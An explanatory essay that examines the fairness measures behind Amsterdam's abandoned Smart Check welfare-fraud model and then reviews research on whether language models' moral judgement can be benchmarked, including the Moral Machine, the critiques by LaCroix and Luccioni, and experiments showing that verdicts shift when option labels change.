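The city began to design a replacement for this first screening in 2019. That year, it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of them, using a system that outperformed its caseworkers and avoided bias against vulnerable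 groups. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features of each applicant, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score. The model flagged an application if the applicant's risk score was above 0.56.

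Employees decided what happened to a flagged application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

The label "investigation-worthy" in the training records was open to interpretation, as the city admitted, so if staff had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could learn the same bias. The records were also unrepresentative of the people the model would screen. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

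### Four measures of one model

Readers can reconstruct what happened to 1,000 applicants in each group from the percentages Lighthouse published for the first version of the model. "Blameless" here means the application did not warrant investigation.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and warranted investigation | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but blameless | 137 | 177 |
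| Not flagged, but warranted investigation | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and blameless | 393 | 226 |

These counts give at least four measures of fairness. Each treats the model as fair if the two groups have the same percentage.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the flagged applicants are blameless? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
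| False positive rate | How many of the blameless applicants does the model flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | How many of all applicants are blameless and flagged? | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could each make a valid complaint about the model. Its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, but among people who had done nothing wrong, it was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants also fared worse on the share flagged and the false positive share.

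People often confuse the names of these measures, so it is safer to check what a percentage is a percentage of. Lighthouse sometimes writes "false positive rate" where it means the false positive share, the measure the city used. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for people who build the city's models, labels the formula for the share flagged "Positive Predictive Value", which normally means the share of flags that are right.

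Lighthouse does not name the dataset behind these figures, but it is probably the past investigations that the city used to train and test the model. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of blameless applicants, which is 53% for the Dutch and 40% for the non-Dutch. The other 47% and 60% warranted investigation. Proportions this high fit the training records but would be very surprising among ordinary applicants. However, the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, close to the 30% gap that Lighthouse reports for a later trial on recent applications, which is some evidence for a different source. If the figures do come from past investigations, they do not show how often Dutch and non-Dutch residents make mistakes or cheat, because officials had already selected these people for investigation.

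### Why the measures cannot all agree

The disagreement between the measures follows from simple algebra. For any one group of applicants, let

- p be the base rate, the proportion whose applications warrant investigation;
- TPR be the true positive rate, the proportion of those applications that the model flags;
- FPR be the false positive rate, the proportion of blameless applicants that the model flags; and
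- FDR be the false discovery rate, the proportion of flagged applicants who are blameless.

Correct flags then make up p × TPR of the group, and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. Since a proportion FDR of the flags are wrong and 1 − FDR are right, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = FDR / (1 − FDR).

Rearranging this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

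In Amsterdam's figures, the base rate for Dutch applicants is about 47% and the true positive rate is about 44%. The formula gives 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 0.259, which matches the published 25.86%. For non-Dutch applicants, the base rate is about 60% and the true positive rate is about 59%. The formula gives 1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592, or about 0.439, which matches the published 43.88%. This checks only the algebra, because the base rates and true positive rates come from the same published percentages.

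The impossibility result follows from the formula. Suppose that two groups have different base rates, and that in each group some of the model's flags are right and some are wrong. If the groups have the same FDR and the same TPR, only p/(1 − p) differs, and it is larger for the group with the higher base rate. That group must therefore have a higher FPR, so the three rates cannot all be equal across the groups.

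The condition is slightly narrower than "imperfect prediction", which is how people often state it. A model that missed half the cases in each group but never flagged a blameless person would be imperfect, yet all three rates would be equal across groups, with FPR and FDR both at zero. The proof doesn't depend on a computer making the predictions, so it applies equally to caseworkers.

Lighthouse makes the stronger claim that reducing bias as measured by the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it as measured by the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both. This is not true. If the city had cancelled a random 41% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen from 43.88% to 25.9%, almost exactly the Dutch figure. Their false discovery rate would have stayed at 33.33%, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion.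 The share flagged would have fallen from 53% to 31%, much closer to the Dutch 35%.

It would still be a poor policy. The model would catch only 35% of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation, instead of 59%. It would also treat people differently because of their nationality, which Dutch equal-treatment law allows only in a few specific cases (Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*). But the example shows that a city can often make a model fairer by one measure without making it less fair by the others. The city cannot make all three rates fully equal unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no wrong flags.

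### The reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts had the first results from running the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

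The analysts tried to correct the model by reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose the records cover 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and that 400 of the Western applications and 600 of the non-Western ones warranted investigation. If each of the 400 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 600 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 500 cases that warranted investigation. Among the remaining applications, each Western one counts as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. The model then learns from records in which nationality makes no difference to whether an application warrants investigation. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

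After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. The bias against men, which the analysts had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that difference had grown. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

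In a 2023 pilot, the city used the model on new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, but the city's own pages say it began in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing them.

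There were probably so many flags because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for the pilot, where applications that warranted investigation were much rarer than in the training records. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse found the reversal harder to explain. The new pattern resembled the caseworkers' bias, but the resemblance does not show where the pattern came from.

The city's account is more favourable. Its research website, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's account, even though Lighthouse used results that the city itself had calculated. A direct comparison might have helped, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot,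 so there was nothing to compare it with.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told councillors he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The team had wanted about another 12 months to improve the algorithm. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this awkward because going back to a biased process was also a decision.

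Three questions about Smart Check are easy to confuse: whether it met the city's measure of fairness, whether that was the right measure, and whether the city should score people for suspicion at all. Evidence helps answer each, but to very different degrees.

### Did the model meet the city's measure?

Once the city had chosen the false positive share, its analysts could produce a conditional result by checking whether the model met that standard. They still needed to decide how much inequality to tolerate, since two groups will almost never have the same percentage. An American hiring rule treats a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate of any group. If the city had applied the same threshold to the false positive share, the first model would have failed, because 13.70% is 77% of 17.68%, but it would have passed with a threshold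 of three-quarters.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that the four-fifths figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that there is no evidence that it captures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. In its handbook, Amsterdam advises its staff to set a threshold that suits each use.

The analysts also had to rule out chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 pilot applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the women's rate would again be 22% higher, but the difference would be 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 22% figure is therefore not enough to rule out chance without an estimate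 of how much the result might vary. In the studies of hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results came without one.

The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting might help migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Lighthouse's tests covered gender, four age bands, three kinds of citizenship and, if full-time and part-time parents are counted separately, three kinds of parenthood. These make 72 combinations. The pilot averaged about 22 applicants for each, far too few to detect anything but a very large bias.

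Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He was right, but no amount of testing could have ruled out discrimination against every possible group, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human beings. Officials can choose whether to introduce a new system, which is one reason to hold it to a higher standard, but a weak reason to keep an old system that does worse on the same test. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

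### Was it the right measure?

The city chose the false positive share because needless investigations burden people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly, so that no group would have a number of wrongly investigated people out of proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was about the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

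The false positive share also had the practical advantage of needing less data. To calculate it, the city needs to know only how many people are in each group and which flags were wrong, while for a false positive rate it also needs to know how many of the people it did not flag were blameless. The only reliable way to find that out is to investigate some of them, which means imposing on people nobody suspects. According to Amsterdam's handbook, the city's version of the false positive share is useful when this information is missing.

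Of the alternative measures, the false positive rate has the best case. The people with the strongest complaint about a needless investigation are those who did nothing to deserve it, and they want to know whether they face the same risk as other blameless people. The false positive share can hide large differences in that risk. Suppose 90% of applications in one group warrant investigation and 10% in another, and the false positive share is 10% in both. The groups are equal by the city's measure, but the model flags every blameless person in the first group and one in nine in the second.

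The effect would be smaller at Amsterdam's base rates, but still substantial. If the false positive share were 15% for both groups, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

However, those base rates probably come from people the city already suspected, and problems are much rarer among ordinary applicants. Suppose that 3% of applications in one group and 5% in the other warrant investigation, and that the model flags 5% of blameless applicants in both. The false positive shares, as proportions of all applicants, are then 4.85% and 4.75%. They are close because nearly everyone is blameless, so a proportion of all applicants is nearly the same as a proportion of the blameless ones. The city's choice was therefore easier to defend for live applications than for its training records.

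The choice between these measures and the false discovery rate matters even when problems are rare. In the same example, 73% of the flags are wrong in the group with fewer problems, compared with 61% in the other. Defenders of the false discovery rate would object that an official who opens a flagged file should have equally good grounds for suspicion, whoever the applicant is. If flags are less reliable for one group, officials visit its members' homes on weaker evidence.

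But a lottery would also produce unequal false discovery rates. If the city picked a tenth of all applicants at random, every blameless person would have the same chance of being investigated. Yet at the base rates implied by Amsterdam's figures, 53% of the Dutch people picked would be blameless, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch. If the lottery is fair, unequal false discovery rates cannot prove that a process is unfair. A defender of the test could reply that being picked in a lottery implies nothing about a person, while a high risk score is a claim about that person. That is a good reason to look into a large gap in the false discovery rate, but not to require equality if doing so harms blameless applicants. For a model whose main harm is needless investigation, the false positive rate seems the better standard, with the city's measure as a reasonable substitute where that rate is too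 hard to estimate.

People could reject this conclusion without making a mathematical mistake. They might care more about the burden on a whole community than about its blameless members' chances of being investigated, especially if investigations stigmatise everyone in it. The City of Amsterdam recommends that its staff discuss the definition of fairness with decision makers and a representative sample of the people affected, and simulate different results so that everyone can see what is at stake. On Openresearch.amsterdam, city data scientists describe looking at a few measures and basing their decisions on one main measure, because nobody can improve all of them at once.

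A system can satisfy even the right measure of fairness through a bad remedy. The city could have equalised its false positive shares by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants, which would have helped no one. Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, makes a similar point in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in the university's newspaper, Cursor. She says there are "a billion ways" to make a model select equal numbers of men and women, and many may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

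Fairness measures also can't settle whether a difference is legal. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts concludes that some measures partly overlap with the legal test for discrimination, but that none can replace a court's judgement. Dutch law forbids an apparently neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group unless there is an objective justification. This requires a legitimate aim and means that are suitable, proportionate to the harm, and no more intrusive than necessary. A false positive rate can help establish that a group is disadvantaged, but not that catching a few more mistaken applications justifies the disadvantage.

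### Should the city score people for suspicion at all?

The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, represented the people who would be subject to the model. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalls that "everyone was against it". In March 2022, before the pilot began, the council advised the city to stop the project.

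Openresearch.amsterdam summarises its reasons:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, because they treated age as a sign of fraud.
- The city was using a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3% and called the method disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

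The city responded to the objection about variables by removing age and several other features, and it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it went ahead, and the council stopped taking part. De Koning doubts that anything would have persuaded its members, who in his view were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. That fear was reasonable after what had happened to 35,000 parents. And two of the three objections had little to do with bias. A model with the same error rates for every group would still have processed everyone's data to find a few wrong applications, and residents would have had no more control over it.

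Others who work with claimants worried about what happens after a mistake. Henk Kroon, of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make errors harder to correct. Lower error rates would not resolve this objection either, though the city could test it by counting how often people appeal and measuring how long corrections take.

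The case for the model is that somebody has to choose which applications to investigate, unless the city checks all of them or none. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated them equally but was very intrusive. Caseworkers also look at personal data, and their suspicions are harder to inspect than the model's list of 15 features. If a model had led to fewer needless investigations, some of the people it was meant to screen would have been better off. According to Lighthouse, the pilot did not show such a reduction. That weakened the argument for Smart Check but did not settle whether a better model would be justified.

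When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers in the existing system, she answered that the council had always said it was there. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems: benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the requirement that claimants document every small change in their lives, and officials' distrust of them.

Outside experts disagree about whether any such system is acceptable. Amnesty International (2023) argues that experience has shown it is almost impossible to build algorithmic systems without bias or discrimination, and it opposes using them for such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. A commission it convened on a similar model weighed the suitability of each variable separately. *Risicoprofilering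 heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, Algorithm Audit's report, says the commission also required that officials be able to explain a selection through the whole chain of decisions, and judged the model's training method too complex for this. Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty, but thinks a good system should be possible in some cases. She also wonders whether the money needed to build one properly would be better spent on preventing fraud.

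Amsterdam's elected councillors had little chance to take a position on the project, because officials told them about it in March 2023, after years of work and shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, says they were informed rather than asked to vote. She was glad that staff had followed so many protocols, but thought the procedures had obscured political questions, such as how the city regards profiling and what it considers justified. The councillors eventually voted in April 2024, when they agreed with Groot Wassink's decision to stop.

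De Zwart, who had formally advised the city to end the project in early November 2023, suggested using the same skills to build a model that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would still involve scoring residents on their personal data, so the council's concerns about privacy and control might remain. But the worst mistake would now be overlooking someone in need rather than flagging someone needlessly, so the city would have to choose its measure of fairness again.

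## Whether a model's moral judgement can be tested

In Amsterdam, people chose a measure of fairness and checked a model against it. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI models can make moral judgements of their own. Language models already advise people on whether to report a colleague or how to care for a dying parent, and AI agents take long series of actions without anyone approving each one. A hospital considering such a model would like a numerical measure of how good the model's moral judgement is.

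### How a moral benchmark works

A moral benchmark consists of scenarios, a reference answer to each, and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. One scenario might describe a nurse who smells alcohol on a surgeon's breath, and the model has to say whether she should report him. The designers pay several people to answer and use the majority's answer as the reference. A model that gives the reference answer in 920 of 1,000 scenarios scores 92%.

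*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of the field by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, describes collections of scenarios that range from eight cases in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variations on the trolley problem. Some designers borrow scenarios from psychologists' questionnaires, and others take them from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

Combining several people's opinions into one reference answer can go wrong even if each person is consistent. Suppose a patient tells a nurse a secret that might put someone else in danger. Three labellers agree that she must stay silent only if her duty of confidentiality covers the secret and the danger is too small to override that duty.

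| | Does the duty cover the secret? | Is the danger too small to override it? | Must she stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labeller 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Labeller 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority says that the duty applies and nothing overrides it, but also that she may speak. A model could match all three reference answers only by contradicting itself, so a consistent model would lose a mark. Snoswell and his co-authors cite this kind of result from collective choice theory as one reason not to treat a crowd's combined judgements as the truth.

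### From what most people prefer to what is right

The best-known collection of moral opinions about machines comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Each player sees a driverless car that cannot avoid an accident and chooses between two outcomes. The outcomes differ in features such as the number of people who die, their age, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Researchers calculate how much each feature changes the chance of being spared. For example, if players spared the young group 70% of the time and the old group 30%, the difference would be 0.4.

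Players tended to favour people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, as Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, recount. Someone could use these results as the answer key for a benchmark and give a model a higher score the more closely its choices match the players'. But calling that score a measure of ethics requires an argument like this:

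1. Most players preferred the car to spare the young.
2. A car ought to do what most players prefer.
3. Therefore, a car ought to spare the young.

The game shows only that players preferred to spare the young. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object that people who use the data as a benchmark infer from this preference that a car ought to spare the young, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume criticised. The inference needs the further premise that a car should do whatever most players prefer, and that premise looks doubtful. Players also tended to spare fit people rather than large ones, so the same premise implies that a car ought to steer towards the heavier pedestrian. Someone who wants to spare the young but finds that conclusion repugnant does not believe the premise. She must have another reason, perhaps that the young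 have more years to lose, and that reason would be just as good if most players had preferred the opposite.

A defender could make the more modest claim that public opinion should have some influence on the rules for public roads. That is reasonable, but it is about who has the right to make the rules. It would also require a better sample of the public than people who chose to play an online game.

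LaCroix and Luccioni have two more objections. The first is that philosophers design dilemmas to bring out a conflict between principles, so a dilemma is a strange choice for a test with correct answers. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 essay about abortion, and it was useful partly because few people have settled opinions about trolleys. Most people say they would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. An answer key leaves out the interesting question, which is what explains the difference. The second objection is that manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer an answer key in which the passenger survives, because buyers may avoid a car that would sacrifice them to save pedestrians.

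### The argument that ethics cannot be benchmarked

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and conclude that nobody can benchmark ethics at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare the model's answers with.
2. It is disputed whether ethics has a ground truth, and whether we could know it if it had.
3. Even if ethics has a ground truth, test cases cannot represent all the situations that a system will meet.

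A benchmark needs a ground truth if its score is supposed to show that a model is ethical. But many useful tests use a reference that nobody regards as the truth. An examiner can mark a learner's driving against the Highway Code without believing that the Code is morally perfect. Some tests need no reference answers. A tester can describe a case twice, changing only the names, and check whether the model gives the same verdict. The tester must assume that names make no moral difference, but does not need to know which verdict is right.

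LaCroix and Luccioni are also right that philosophers disagree about whether ethics has a ground truth. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Emotivists think that moral claims express attitudes and so are neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all such claims are false. This dispute shows that a designer may not simply assume a ground truth, and LaCroix and Luccioni say at one point that this is all they mean to show. To show that a moral benchmark is impossible on this ground, they would need to prove that realism is false or that moral truths are unknowable.

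Designers could also avoid the dispute by testing only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that a chatbot should not help a man poison his wife. An emotivist can endorse that judgement as firmly as a realist, and would find a test that catches failing chatbots just as useful. Snoswell and his colleagues reject ground truth as a goal in moral evaluation, except in extreme cases. Agreement is a good enough basis for a minimum standard, but it is not proof, since whole societies have agreed on terrible things and the people a practice harms may not be asked.

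A model's answers to easy moral cases reveal little about how it will handle hard ones. Oh and Demberg gave Meta's LLaMa3.1-70B model a version of the Moral Machine in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody. It chose correctly more than 99% of the time when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". On the actual Moral Machine dilemmas, it gave the same answer to all 16 wordings of the question in fewer than 13% of cases.

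The last premise, about situations that the test leaves out, applies to every benchmark. Braking trials cannot include every street, yet nobody concludes that braking can't be tested. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that mistakes in unfamiliar situations matter more in ethics than in a game like chess, but mistakes in braking matter too. The premise does show that a score may be a poor guide to what happens after release. A test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a situation that comes up once in a million, while a service with ten million conversations a day will meet it in about ten of them.

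Moral judgement is especially hard to test because a verdict can depend on almost any detail. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of a surprise party. Engineers know roughly what affects braking, such as speed, darkness and rain, and can vary each of them in tests. Nobody has a complete list of the details that can change a moral verdict, so nobody can be sure of having sampled them properly.

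LaCroix and Luccioni's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. A score cannot show that a model is ethical unless someone also defends the reference answers and gives reasons to expect the model to behave similarly outside the test.

### Scoring against named values

LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to stop calling models ethical and instead report that "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". Researchers who use this form have to say what the values are and whose they are. The result is conditional, like the finding that Amsterdam's model met the city's measure of fairness.

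Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), presents a benchmark that uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and freedom. She estimates how likely a model is to give each possible answer, and compares those probabilities with the proportions of people in each country who gave it. On a question about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. She presents such results as descriptions. A Dutch ministry might reject the model because of this result, but that decision would rest on Dutch values.

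Johnson also avoids the nurse problem, because she compares whole distributions and never has to reduce a country's disagreements to one official answer. A model could still match the national figures closely while giving answers that a minority in the country finds intolerable.

LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values because, in their view, values are clearly relative to someone. This makes reports clearer but leaves the ethical question open. A model could align perfectly with a slave-owner's values, so a reader who learns that a model aligns with certain values still has to decide whether those values are good.

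### What 69 papers tested

To find out what researchers test, Snoswell and his co-authors searched academic databases between March and July 2025 for papers published since 2020 that evaluated language models' moral competence. They included only papers with experiments, read each in full, and followed citations in both directions until six rounds of searching turned up nothing new. That left 69 papers, half of them from 2024.

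| What the paper did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Asked models for verdicts | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of test cases | 66 |
| Compared answers with a reference | 52 |
| Asked models for reasons | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook | 13 |
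| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 |
| Tested whether models notice that they need more information | 3 |

Three-quarters of the papers in this sample compared models' answers with a reference, and only about one in seven checked whether a reasonable person could give the answer. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict. Newer papers may use better methods, and there are probably more than twice as many papers now, since the number was doubling about every 14 months.

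Snoswell and colleagues are most critical of how the test cases are prepared. A typical scenario is a few sentences long and mentions little beyond the morally relevant facts. They estimate that the person who writes such a scenario has done 99% of the work, and the test covers only the last 1%. Suppose an AI agent sorts an elderly man's post and pays his bills. A benchmark might tell it that his nephew is stealing from him and ask what to do. An agent doing this job would see 400 emails and a year of bank statements, and nobody would have told it that there was a moral problem. They found only one paper among the 69 surveyed that gave models anything like this raw material.

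### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing whether models notice moral issues in long, unedited records, such as the logs of AI agents at work. They also propose testing whether a model asks for missing facts before giving a verdict, and whether a user or community can steer it towards their own moral outlook without pushing it into monstrous views.

One proposal is to test a model against what people in a society with many moral outlooks expect of one another, rather than against correct answers. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can go on disagreeing about moral questions. Under this proposal, a reasonable agent has four characteristics, which a tester could look for in a chatbot's reply when a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes.

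- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range. The chatbot could reasonably favour either the move or more help at home, but not locking him in his bedroom.
- It can give adequate reasons for them, such as his safety, his independence and her own exhaustion.
- It treats morally similar cases alike, so a son who asked the same thing would get the same advice.
- Its mistakes are reasonable ones. It might overestimate how well he can cope, because she left something out, but it should not ignore his wishes altogether.

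This approach still needs a standard, because someone has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and "reasonable" is itself a thick concept. But people who disagree about the care home can probably agree that locking him in is unacceptable, so the standard requires less agreement than an answer key.

Members of the same research group have tried some of these ideas. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked models and people to analyse cases in stages by picking out the morally relevant features, connecting them with reasons, and building an argument for a conclusion. Lazar, one of the researchers, reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the models' work at least as highly as the people's. The models did less well when the relevant facts were buried in irrelevant detail, but this study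 used only twelve cases. The group later built 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, surrounding conversations and deliberate distractions. Capable models picked out much the same features with or without these additions, although a very small model failed completely.

Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases in a benchmark called MoReBench, and the best models scored 60–70%. Nobody knew what a person would have scored. Lazar and a colleague gave models the instructions that the philosophers had received and asked them to write the criteria themselves. By the benchmark's own scoring method, the models' criteria matched the philosophers' by as much as 89%. The models' original scores also rose when the researchers removed ambiguous wording from the philosophers' criteria, so part of what had looked like poor moral reasoning was the result of poorly drafted criteria.

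The group can also test coherence without deciding which choices are right. For each of 100 statements, the researchers wrote seven versions, each better or more important than the last, and asked models to choose between each version and an unrelated statement. Suppose a model chooses a £1,000 donation to a hospice over the replanting of a park in 12 of 20 trials, but chooses a £10,000 donation in only 9. Those choices are inconsistent, whatever hospices and parks are worth. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model not yet trained as an assistant scored 10%.

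### Performance and competence

A language model can answer a moral question correctly for bad reasons. Models have been trained on most of the moral dilemmas that philosophers have published, along with the commentary on them, so a model might score well in the way that a student who has memorised last year's exam paper does well if the teacher sets it again. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguishes two things that a high score might show: moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that talk of models' "moral expertise" presumes an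 ability that nobody can yet test for.

If a model gives good answers because it responds to the right considerations, people have some reason to expect good answers in cases it has never seen, but they have much less reason if it is repeating familiar patterns.

The researchers suggest several ways to tell moral reasoning from pattern matching. Testers can write new cases that resemble a familiar wrong but differ in what matters. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes a case involving artificial insemination and tangled family relationships. It looks like incest but raises different ethical questions, so a model that condemns it as incest is probably matching patterns. Testers can also change one detail at a time, to check that a model's verdict on a lie depends on whether it protects a surprise party and not on whether someone tells it on a Monday.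 Or they can ask a model to apply the principles of medical ethics in one case and military rules of engagement in another, to see whether it can switch.

These tests still examine outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence of competence. A model could pass because its training included similar tricks, but each new kind of variation it handles makes memorisation a less likely explanation. The tests also do not settle whose morality a model should follow, which the researchers recognise as a separate problem. They suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require an international effort.

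May does not think current models are morally competent. Lazar thinks they are closer to some aspects of competence than most people believe, and probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. They disagree partly because they are discussing slightly different abilities. Lazar's experiments mainly test whether models can recognise and understand moral reasons in written cases, while May wants evidence that such reasons produce the models' answers. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* argues more generally that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

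### When a new label reverses the answer

The clearest evidence that a model's moral verdicts can depend on morally irrelevant details comes from an experiment with option labels. An earlier study had put Moral Machine dilemmas to several language models and reported their preferences. Oh and Demberg repeated the study with LLaMa2-7B, a small model from 2023, and got almost identical results. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences reversed on nearly all of the nine features.

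A flaw in the earlier study explains most of this. In dilemmas about group size, "Case 1" was the option that spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour larger groups three times out of four, and one that always chose the second option would seem to favour smaller groups just as often. LLaMa2-7B leaned towards "Case 1" under the old labels and nearly always chose "(B)" under the new ones, so the earlier study had measured its bias towards particular labels.

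Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and tried other small changes, such as different punctuation or a question in place of an instruction. The largest model they tested this way, LLaMa3.1-70B, was steadier but still erratic. They also tested pairs of outcomes that differed in only one feature, and counted an answer as flipped if it was not the same under the original wording and two variants. On average, 16% of answers flipped when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between larger and smaller groups, and 70% when it was between men and women.

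Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas, but the figure for men and women does not support this very well. A model that picked at random would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases and flip in the other 75%, which is close to the 70% figure. We should expect a similar result from a model that treats killing a man and killing a woman as morally equal but has to name one of them. Oh and Demberg agree that declining would be a better answer. One model, LLaMa2-13B, did decline most of the time, and they left it out of the results because it had given too few valid answers.

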